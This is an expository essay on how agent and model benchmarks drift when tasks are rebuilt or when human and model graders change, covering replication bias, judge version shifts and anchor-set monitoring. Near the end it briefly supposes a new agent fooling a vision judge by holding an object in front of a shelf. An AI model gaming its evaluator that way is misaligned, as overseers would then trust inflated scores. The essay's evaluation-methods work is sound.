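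The choice of rule changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest models since AlexNet. Comparing success rates from different versions of a benchmark therefore reveals little, even if both teams follow nearly the same procedure. The models' ranking was much more stable. Agents' ranking also remained stable when Buchanan and colleagues repaired their command-line tasks.

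Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the order survives. Give each classifier a skill s, and let the difficulty of the images in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If a classifier's chance of success on an image depends only on its skill minus the image's difficulty, its accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Harder images raise μ and lower every score, but a more skilled classifier always scores higher.

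The model also applies to the two Playhouse agents. If difficulty varies equally in both sets, a two-point lead when agents succeed about 88% of the time becomes a four-point lead on a set where they succeed half the time. A harder set can therefore make a small difference in skill easier to see. But the model assumes that every scenario tests the same skill. A new version that tests a different skill, such as working out strangely worded requests, could change the agents' ranking as well as their scores.

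### Noise in the workers' votes

The fall in accuracy was puzzling because the matched images looked no harder than the originals. Workers had selected them slightly more often, 73% of the time compared with 71%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to the matching itself:

1. Every image has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate.
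2. The original ImageNet images had already passed a filter, so most had high true frequencies. The new candidates came straight from Flickr, and many had low ones.
3. Suppose eight out of ten workers select an original image and eight out of ten select a candidate from Flickr. The Flickr image is more likely to owe its eight votes to luck, because images that deserve eight votes are rarer on Flickr.
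4. Matching images by votes therefore pairs the originals with new images that are, on average, harder to recognise.
5. Models do worse on images that people find harder to recognise, so accuracy falls.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If you flip each coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. That coin will seem to match the coins that always land heads, and you can only tell them apart by flipping them more.

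The researchers measured selection frequency again by showing each image to 40 new workers. The average was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Frequencies rose for both sets, partly because the researchers had screened their workers, but the new images' average went from two points above the originals' to 4.5 points below.

The original votes show the same bias. When the researchers repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. When they used five votes to choose images and the rest to check them, the first five overstated the images' selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

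Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how far accuracy would have fallen if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40 fresh votes reduced the average fall from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some of the same bias remained, since 40 votes are noisy too. A standard statistical correction lowered the estimate to 4.6 points, and a model of the noise lowered it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The remaining gap could come from real differences between the photographs or from overfitting to the original ones.

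### Matching scenarios with a predictor

A team that renews an agent benchmark could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it wants new scenarios as hard as the old ones. It runs a reference agent ten times on each candidate scenario, grades the continuations with a success predictor, and picks candidates whose success rates match those of the old set. If the candidates come from episodes in which people tried to defeat the agent, most are harder than the old scenarios, and those that match will include many hard scenarios on which the agent got lucky.

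Engstrom and colleagues' simplified version of the problem shows how large the effect could be. It describes the true rates in the candidate pool by a Beta(α, β) distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, and those in the original set by Beta(α + 1, β). With n noisy readings per item, the matched set is a mixture. A share

n / (n + α + β)

of it follows the original distribution, and the rest follows the candidate pool as if nobody had filtered it.

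If α = 1 and β = 2, the reference agent succeeds on average in 50% of continuations of the old scenarios and 33% of continuations of the candidates. With ten continuations each, 10/13 of the new version resembles the old set and 3/13 resembles the pool. If the team matches every later version to the one before it, using the same pool, the resemblance to the old set shrinks by the same factor each time.

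| Version | Agent's true success rate, 10 continuations per scenario | With 40 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 46% | 49% |
| Third | 43% | 48% |
| Fourth | 41% | 47% |

The agent has not changed, and the data used for matching would show a perfect match at each renewal. Fresh continuations of the chosen scenarios would expose the problem if the predictor's errors are random. But if the predictor misreads an instruction, it will misgrade the fresh continuations too, so people need to grade some of them.

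*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* suggests that researchers could make the suite as accurate as they like by choosing or filtering scenarios according to their effect on its correlation with interactive evaluation. This suggestion has a similar problem, because the original correlation rested on about 19 agents. If agents' scores on 160 candidate scenarios were pure noise, about 25 of the scenarios would by luck have a correlation above 0.24 with the live scores of those 19 agents. A suite of these 25 would have a correlation of roughly 0.9 with the same live scores, but none with the scores of any other agents. Real scenarios are not pure noise, but a team that selects them this way should set aside some agents to check the result.

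### Many rounds of trying to fool a model

Language researchers have more experience with rebuilding benchmarks repeatedly. In natural language inference, a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), annotators wrote statements meant to fool the current model, and the researchers trained a stronger model for the next round. Over three rounds, the models became more robust and the test sets harder, so a model's score on the newest round could not show how much it had improved. The Dynabench platform later extended this approach to other tasks.

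Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, designed a longer experiment that separates the two changes. They collected training data rather than test items. In each of 20 rounds, three separate groups of paid workers each wrote 550 statements about the same ten passages:

- One group wrote without seeing a model.
- One group tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout.
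- One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

At least three other workers checked each label. The researchers measured progress on a fixed test set of roughly 1,000 statements about the same passages. They and five other specialists had written these statements without using a model to choose them. Individual workers labeled 93.2% of the statements correctly.

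Ordinary data collection produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds, so an experiment of three or four rounds at this scale would have favored it. By the twentieth round, the model trained on data from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data.

The group with the unchanging model served as a control. Its workers fooled the model at a roughly constant rate throughout, so workers in general had not become worse at the task. The decline in the third group's rate therefore reflects better models. Running an old agent on every new version of a benchmark provides the same kind of control.

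Wallace and colleagues found that adversarial statements in their data had more varied wording and grammar and fewer accidental clues to the answer. Critics had worried that adversarial collection would narrow the data to odd cases that models find difficult. But Wallace and colleagues also cite earlier work in which one round of adversarial data improved accuracy only on adversarial tests. Their own test covered the same ten passages as the training data, so it does not show how far the benefit extends beyond those passages.

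The harder statements were also more often unclear. Workers discarded 37% of the statements from the third group during checking, compared with 30% of the ordinary ones. A predictor that replaced those checkers would have had to detect the unclear statements itself.

### Automated rounds of harder tasks

By 2026, language models could write the new tasks as well as solve them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBench-Harness*, automated the whole cycle for programming problems from CodeContests and for AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. In each round, the system does the following:

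1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 reviews the results so far and edits the instructions for generating tasks.
2. It writes new tasks based on the originals, each with a program that checks answers.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 attempt the tasks.
4. The system keeps, develops or replaces each task depending on the results. Its aim is a low average score and a wide gap between the two models.

The first programming round shows how much a faulty grader can change a score. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 30.0% and GPT-5.4 25.8%, but 121 of the 180 attempts had failed because of their format, for example when the model wrapped its answer in an explanation. The system then required explicit markers around answers. In the next round, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 94.8% and GPT-5.4 59.1%, although Chen and colleagues say the tasks were no easier.

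They also report that the gap between the two models grew from 4 points in the first round to 55 in the tenth. But the formatting failures had hidden most of the first-round gap. The gap on the original CodeContests problems was 25 points, so the system roughly doubled it.

Chen and colleagues tested three other models that were not used to generate the tasks. The table shows their scores with reasoning turned on.

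| Model | AIME 2024 | After five rounds | CodeContests | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (wrote the tasks) | 73.3% | 63.3% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (in the loop) | 6.7% | 10.0% | 58.6% | 29.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 53.3% | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90.0% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 16.7% | 79.9% | 58.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 trailed all three outside models on the original mathematics problems but led them all on the new ones. Chen and colleagues interpret the lower scores as showing that the new tasks are challenging and discriminating, but the change in ranking suggests that the process also favours the model that wrote the tasks. The system looks for tasks on which the two models in the loop differ, and since Claude Sonnet 5 is much the stronger of the two, these will mostly be tasks it can solve. There are only 30 mathematics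 problems, so its lead over Kimi could be chance, but its 30-point lead over DeepSeek is less likely to be.

The tasks also began to test different abilities. In one programming problem, solvers were originally given a list of nonzero whole numbers and had to find a second list that, multiplied with the first item by item, summed to zero. By round nine, they had to read a faulty checking program and find an input that would fool it. In the mathematics track, 63% of the original problems required deriving a formula. None of the new ones did, and 70% of them required an answer in a strict data format. The new mathematics problems may be a useful test, but they no longer measure skill at competition mathematics.

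Chen and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 5, to assess the tasks from every round. The table shows the share of tasks that passed and how often people agreed with the model's assessments on a sample.

| Question | Programming, final round (average of all rounds) | Mathematics, final round (average of all rounds) | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task a sound development of the original? | 95% (91%) | 90% (83%) | 85% |
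| Does it test the intended ability? | 78% (61%) | 80% (78%) | 68% |
| Does its checker reliably tell right answers from wrong ones? | 90% (62%) | 93% (69%) | 85% |
| Does it pass all three? | 70% (44%) | 70% (49%) | 80% |

The checkers' reliability collapsed in round eight of the programming track and round four of the mathematics track, then recovered. Chen and colleagues regard these collapses as a temporary cost of exploring harder tasks, which is reasonable if only the last round matters. But a team that released every round as a new version would have published the bad ones too, and would not have seen the problem in the models' scores. In the mathematics track, the gap between the two models was between 70 and 73 points in rounds two and three, and it was still in that range in round four, when reliability collapsed.

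Some tasks in the final versions are still doubtful, since 30% failed at least one check. The judge was least reliable at deciding whether a task tests the intended ability, which is the question most relevant to metric drift. Chen and colleagues also did not compare models' scores with an outside measure, such as the models' results in new competitions.

### Correcting labels instead of replacing tasks

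Huang and colleagues revise DeepFact, the benchmark of claims from AI-written research reports, more conservatively, keeping the claims and changing only the labels. To measure accuracy, they prepared 143 hidden claims with known answers for the test set. They inserted an error into 120 of them and checked the other 23 against the cited source. The specialists later agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

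The specialists' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4% when they first audited an agent, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents. The first agent was right about 73% of the time, so the specialists and the agent together did better than either alone. The specialists corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden claims after reading a correct verdict from the agent. They kept a correct answer despite a wrong verdict on 13.3%, and switched to a wrong answer on 2.8%.

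This is the clearest evidence among these rebuilds that a revision made a benchmark more accurate, though part of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again. No group of specialists rechecked the benchmark's answers without an agent's help. The hidden claims may also differ from ordinary ones, because most contain a deliberately inserted error.

The first round took 65.5% of the specialists' total time, and the last took less than 6%, because fewer claims remained in dispute. Huang and colleagues also calculated that final accuracy would have been 89.5% if specialists had reviewed a random three quarters of the disagreements in each round, and 76.2% if they had reviewed a random quarter.

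A success predictor could flag old labels in the test suite for review in the same way. Reviewers could then correct annotators' plain mistakes. Review would help less with borderline cases, which are more common, because reviewers persuaded by the predictor might only replace one convention with another.

Huang and colleagues plan to let agents do most of the future auditing, under two rules. An audit starts only when a new model beats the current labels on the hidden claims. Specialists recheck the benchmark when more than 5% of its verdicts have changed, or about 31 of the test set's 621 claims. This recheck is meant to stop the labels from gradually adapting to the tendencies of the agents that propose and review changes.

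Both rules have weaknesses. With 143 hidden claims, an accuracy of 90.9% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a model that is no better than the current labels could often beat them by luck. The 5% rule counts only the changes an auditor accepts, so an agent that rejected every good correction would never trigger a human review.

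## How human and model graders change over time

A test suite can keep the same scenarios for years while its annotators or judge model change. Evaluators usually detect any resulting shift in grading by regrading an anchor set, whose items and trusted labels stay fixed.

### People regrading the same work

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, each researcher rated six ideas from a language model and one control idea taken from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The control idea was the same in both waves, and nobody told the researchers they would see it again.

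Between the waves, the team fitted a model-based evaluator to the first ratings. It predicted people's ratings of held-out ideas far better than an evaluator that gave all eight criteria equal weight. The team then used it to pick the six AI ideas for the second wave from the same pool of 100 candidates per researcher. People rated these 0.29 points higher than the first six on a scale from 0 to 10, but the rating of the unchanged control idea rose by 0.44 points, so the increase isn't clear evidence that the new selection was better.

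To separate better ideas from more generous ratings, the team used a difference-in-differences calculation. For each researcher, it is

(AI ideas, wave 2 − AI ideas, wave 1) − (control, wave 2 − control, wave 1).

The average was −0.16 points, so the apparent gain had disappeared. The evaluator matched people's ratings at one point in time, but choosing ideas with it brought no detectable improvement three weeks later.

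The evidence for a general rise in leniency is weak because the 95% interval for the control idea's gain, −0.12 to 1.01 points, includes zero. The interval for the corrected gain, −0.77 to 0.45, still includes the original 0.29. I estimate from the published spread that reliably detecting a true gain of 0.29 would take about 550 researchers. The correction works only if ratings of both kinds of idea drift equally. Every researcher had already seen the control idea, but fewer than half of the second wave's AI ideas were repeats, so familiarity could have raised the control idea's rating more.

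The evidence that individual ratings are unstable is stronger. The two ratings of the control idea had an intraclass correlation (a measure of repeatability) of only 0.59. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to move by 4.4 points before they could be confident that the person had really changed their mind. They found no significant change in how much weight people gave to criteria such as originality and clarity.

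The same calculation works for agents. Suppose annotators pass 60% of an old agent's continuations in January and 70% of a new agent's in June. In June they also regrade 200 random continuations from January and pass 64% of them. The new agent's lead is then 6 points instead of 10. If 12% of the regraded marks changed in either direction, the 4-point shift has a standard error of 2.4 points. A team would need to regrade about 600 continuations to detect a shift that size reliably.

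### Choosing which old items to regrade

Testing organisations call this procedure trend scoring. *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections* (Li and Brown, 2013) describes a version for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. When the testing company ETS gave the same test a second time, raters rescored random samples of the first group's answers, and the researchers compared the new scores with the original ones.

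*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes two alternatives to random sampling. A balanced sample takes equal numbers from each original score, and a proportional sample keeps the original mix of scores. Balanced sampling guarantees enough failures to study, but a simple comparison of averages can then show drift where there is none.

Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and annotators correctly label 90% of successes and 90% of failures. A team picks 100 continuations that the annotators passed and 100 that they failed. If other annotators apply the same standard, they will pass about 88% of the first group and 35% of the second. The overall pass rate rises from 50% to 61%, so the new annotators seem much more lenient.

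The cause is the same as in the ImageNet rebuild, where selecting images by noisy votes made them look easier than they were. Here, 31% of the continuations marked as failures were successes. Weighting the marked successes and failures by their original shares, 74% and 26%, brings the regraded pass rate back to 74%.

Regular practice may also limit drift. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, 46 experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays from a graduate admissions test. The effect of calibrating them on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring. Annotators of agent videos could grade a few examples with agreed grades before they start, though this would only keep them close to the standard those examples set.

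### A new version of the same judge

Model judges change more abruptly, because their developers replace them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether newer judges are stricter, as people often assume. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same 348 research proposals, with the same prompt and settings. The proposals were derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences, and reviewers' assessments of those submissions served as a reference for which proposals were sound.

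They describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b).

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the proposal on several criteria, w is the weight of each criterion, b is an offset, and g turns the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change any of these, and the repair depends on which ones change.

| Kind of change | What changes in the judge | Effect on scores | Repair |
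|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The offset, b | Scores rise or fall, but the order stays the same | Calibrate old scores to the new scale |
| Order | The weights, w | Some proposals swap places | Rescore the old proposals or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | The scoring function, g, becomes flat | Most proposals get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

The three replacements shifted scores in different directions and in different ways. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores. The anchors are 48 of the proposals, chosen to include clean and clearly flawed ones.

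| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation of clean from flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
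| Main kind of change | Origin | Order | Resolution |

Gemma's average shift was small because large changes in opposite directions mostly offset each other. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. A single correction for strictness cannot remove both changes. They may also be an improvement, since the new version separated clean from flawed proposals much better.

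The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, and when it listed defects without scoring, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones. A team that read only the explanations could easily have missed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, but the old version's scores were still much more spread out.

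Some of the changes in the top 30% are ordinary noise, since regrading with the same version also moves proposals in and out of the top group. The new version added a further 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Most of Mistral's 59% therefore comes from the judge's inconsistency before the replacement.

Zhang and Yang also tested whether differences in subject knowledge caused the disagreement between versions. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same background facts about each proposal, but this barely narrowed the gap. Irrelevant facts in the same format had at least as much effect.

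### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose an audit for use before a new judge starts work. It takes about 200 model calls, roughly enough to grade 48 anchors twice with each version. The team checks for problems in this order:

1. If more than half of the scores fall on one value, or the judge barely separates clean from flawed anchors, do not use it.
2. If the two versions agree less about the order of the anchors than either version agrees with itself on a second pass, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
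3. If the order is stable but the versions put more than 10% of the anchors on different sides of the pass mark, calibrate the scores.

The order of the checks matters because calibrating a judge that gives everything the same score would achieve nothing. However, the last two checks are harder to separate than they appear in the list. On the wider pool, even the two Qwen versions agreed less with each other than each did with itself, although Zhang and Yang classify Qwen mainly as a change of origin. A linear correction could remove much of Qwen's average shift, but it removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

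The researchers set the thresholds after seeing much of the data, then tested them on two more judge replacements. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of the anchors changed sides, so the audit recommended calibration. The audit correctly detected the shift but underestimated it. On the wider pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of the proposals changed sides. Calibration based on the anchors reduced that share to 19%. The audit also recommended calibration for a change from DeepSeek's flash model to its pro model, because the pro model was more lenient.

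### What carries over to agent trajectories

These shifts would probably differ in size in agent evaluation. When the same two Mistral versions graded 48 code reviews, the newer one was more lenient but still distinguished good work from bad. If the result changes that much between two kinds of text, it could easily change again for screenshots or videos.

The three kinds of change have counterparts in success marks. A change of origin makes the judge accept more of both successes and failures, or fewer of both. A change of order affects some kinds of continuation, such as near misses or unusual solutions, more than others, and can reverse the ranking of two agents. A loss of resolution makes the true and false positive rates nearly equal, so every agent gets nearly the same score.

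Replacing GPT-5.1 with the stricter GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's Universal Verifier has an effect similar to moving the zero point of its scale. Based on the verifier's published error rates, the same agent, with a true success rate of 50%, would score 49% with GPT-5.1 and about 35% with GPT-5.2.

The audit needs some changes for yes/no marks. One of the two marks always covers at least half of the cases, so the rule about how many scores share a single value no longer works. The difference between the true and false positive rates can replace it. Checking whether the order has changed requires a probability from the judge, or separate error rates for different agents and kinds of failure. With 100 real failures among the anchors, a rise in the false positive rate from 15% to 30% would be about 2.6 standard errors, so an audit of this size can detect only large changes.

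Agent benchmarks also have the advantage that a team can store every continuation. When it replaces a judge, it can regrade all the old agents' recordings without more human grading and publish a consistent set of scores. It can then use the human marks on some of those recordings to check whether the new judge is more accurate than the old one or just different.

### Telling a worse agent from a changed judge

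If scores fall between two dates, either the agent or the judge may have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, addresses this problem for companies that monitor a chatbot or other product continuously. The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside a few hundred answers with human ratings. Record the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings.
2. As new answers arrive, have the judge score a sample of them. At regular intervals, have it rescore a randomly chosen anchor as well.
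3. Accumulate evidence separately on whether the scores of new answers have fallen and whether the gap on the anchors has changed.
4. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set waiting period after the new answers do, conclude that the judge has changed. If only the new answers raise an alarm within that period, conclude that the product has become worse.

The method works because the anchors and their human ratings never change. A worse product cannot affect them, so a lasting change in the gap must come from the judge. If the judge and the product have both changed, the team still attributes the change in the gap to the judge under this rule, because the judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the product. The team then has to recalibrate the judge before checking the product.

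To decide when to raise an alarm, Li treats the evidence as a series of bets. Let g be the gap on one anchor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let q₀ be its average before monitoring. A bet starts with a wealth of 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(q₀ − g) or 1 − λ(q₀ − g),

depending on the direction of change it is looking for. The stake λ depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected multiplier is 1, and the chance that a bet's wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five rating criteria and two directions, there are ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how often the team looks.

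Repeating an ordinary significance test makes a false alarm more likely. When Li ran one after every rescored anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs on chatbot answers and 67% of those on summaries. A benchmark team that checks its judge every week would have a similar problem if it treated each check as the only one.

The table shows how often the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 60 simulated runs. The more lenient judge was a newer Gemini model, and the stricter one was the original model with a harsher prompt.

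| Change in the judge | Anchors | Waiting period | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | 50, one after every 20 answers | 50 answers | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| More lenient model | 200, one after every 5 answers | 50 answers | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one after every 5 answers | 50 answers | 50 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one after every 5 answers | 300 answers | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

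With too few anchors, the method can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product, which can be worse than missing an alarm. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores and used the smaller anchor set, the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. The scores of new answers triggered an alarm long before the anchors provided enough evidence. A more lenient judge cannot cause this mistake, because the monitor only checks for falling scores, but the leniency could hide a real decline in the product.

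A test suite with separate releases can avoid this race. The team can regrade the whole anchor set before it scores any new agent, so it learns of any change in the judge before interpreting the results. If the judge is a model whose weights the team has stored, the team can also keep using the same judge.

### The same judge on different cases

Freezing the judge does not keep its accuracy constant. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues studied this in *PromptOps* (2026), using human ratings of online shopping chatbot conversations. They repeatedly adjusted a judge's prompt to match the ratings as conversations arrived, and abruptly changed the mix of low and high ratings after item 214. The last adjustment before the change came at item 163 and the next at item 265, so the same judge graded the new mix for about 50 items.

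The table shows the judge's average error, on a scale from 1 to 5, for one type of change. The methods that rewrite the rubric change the judge's scoring instructions, SIMBA adds rules and examples to the prompt, and the last method only selects examples.

| Judge and method | Before the change | Just after | After one adjustment | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewritten rubric | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
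| Gemma 4, rewritten rubric | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4, selected examples | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The judges that fitted the old cases best had the largest increase in error on the new ones. For Gemma, prompts with rewritten rubrics had the smallest error before the change but the largest just after it. The published figures imply that the error of the original, unadjusted GPT prompt fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.6 after the change, so the new cases were not harder for every judge. Adjusting the prompts had probably made them too specific to the earlier cases.

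Recalibration recovered part of the loss. By the end, all 12 combinations of judge and method again had a lower error than the original prompt across all three types of change, but for most of them the advantage was smaller than before the change. When Kleinkop and colleagues checked the GPT judge more often, adjusting its rubric whenever its error over 20 conversation turns became too large, its overall error fell from 0.53 to 0.47.

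These recoveries used human ratings of every turn, available immediately. A benchmark team trying to reduce annotation would have only a small sample of ratings, and would get it later. The experiment therefore shows that recalibration can work with plentiful labels, but not how few labels would be enough.

### Automated essay scoring

Testing companies have faced these problems for longer than AI researchers, because they use software to score essays in exams that must mean the same thing from year to year. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed criteria for deciding whether such software is good enough. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe three that ETS and others commonly use:

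- The software's correlation or weighted kappa with human scores is at least 0.70. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.
- Its agreement with a person is less than 0.10 below the agreement between two people.
- Its average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

For yes/no marks, weighted kappa is the same as Cohen's kappa. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, annotators are right 90% of the time on both successes and failures, and a predictor is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, kappa is 0.63 between two annotators and 0.55 between the predictor and one annotator. The predictor fails the first criterion, as the annotators would, but passes the second.

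The third criterion is too loose for comparing agents. At a 60% success rate, 0.15 standard deviations is about 7 percentage points, which is more than the difference between many competing agents. That tolerance may be reasonable for one essay in a long exam, where the error has little effect on the total score, but a success predictor determines the agent's whole score.

Passing the usual criteria doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item on which the software's weighted kappa was 0.86 and its average score almost matched the human average. Yet when used to predict the average score that many raters would give, the software had only 25% less error than assigning everyone the same score. Calculating this reduction requires two or more human ratings on a sample of answers, which a benchmark with one mark per continuation would not have.

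ETS has also used software to check whether human raters have changed how they score. In *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014) compared human scores on the GRE writing test with those from ETS's e-rater software. They concluded that monitoring the difference over time helps keep the meaning of the scores consistent. If the software is frozen, a growing difference suggests that either the raters or the essays have changed. Having people rescore some old essays can show which. A frozen success predictor could help detect similar changes in annotators, even if it is not accurate enough to replace them.

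At first, ETS used e-rater on the GRE mainly to check a human score, and another person graded the essay if the two scores differed too much. *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* deliberately trained the software on a biased sample. The need for extra human judgments rose by 5% to 8%, but the final scores agreed better with all-human scoring, probably because the extra disagreements sent more essays to a second person. Bias in the software mostly costs money when it is used as a check, but goes directly into the result when the software alone sets the score.

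ETS has since given software a larger role. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for counting the software's score alongside a human score. For the TOEFL, according to ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024), a person and a model both evaluate every answer, and a second person reviews disagreements. For the version introduced in January 2026, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025), software scores the speaking and writing answers, and ETS uses human ratings to train and oversee it.

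People no longer score every answer on the new test. According to the test's technical manual, as quoted by the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources (2025), human raters score the answers on which the software has low confidence. Certified raters also regularly review a random sample of all answers, which is essential because the software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. ETS still collects new human ratings, even though it has many years of experience with automated scoring and far more control over its questions than a team has over new agents' behaviour.

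### What an anchor set misses

An anchor set can only show how a grader performs on the kinds of item it contains. If a new agent learns to fool the judge by holding an object in front of a shelf, the anchors won't reveal the error unless an earlier agent did the same. The judge will grade the anchors as accurately as before but score the new agent too high. The reference episodes that DeepMind used to check its annotators, and the hidden claims in DeepFact, have the same limitation.

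The shopping conversations in *PromptOps* illustrate how this could happen without deception. A frozen judge would have rated conversations from before the change the same way again, so regrading them would have shown no problem. Its error rose because the new conversations were different. Essay scoring now has a similar problem with AI-written text. ETS describes a study that used trained raters and e-rater to compare AI-written essays with human ones and found important differences between the two kinds of writing. An anchor set of older, human-written essays could not have tested how e-rater handles AI-written ones.

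Anchors can also miss a change that affects only a few kinds of task. Li's method combines the anchors from all topics because splitting them by topic would leave too few in each. If a new judge is worse only at counting objects, the overall gap might hardly change. In a suite with 16 categories, 200 anchors would leave about 12 per category, which is enough to detect a complete failure but little else.

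Human labels can also become outdated. If people start to expect a household robot to put things away neatly, a continuation that annotators once passed may no longer count as a success. A judge that follows the new standard will then disagree with the old labels and appear to have drifted. Li suggests relabelling the anchors periodically. Teams that do this should keep the old labels, since the difference between the two sets measures how far the human standard has moved.

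Human graders can find new behaviour by marking a new agent's own continuations, but the sample size limits what they find. A random sample of 100 continuations has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 3% of continuations, but only about a 10% chance if the behaviour occurs in 0.1%.
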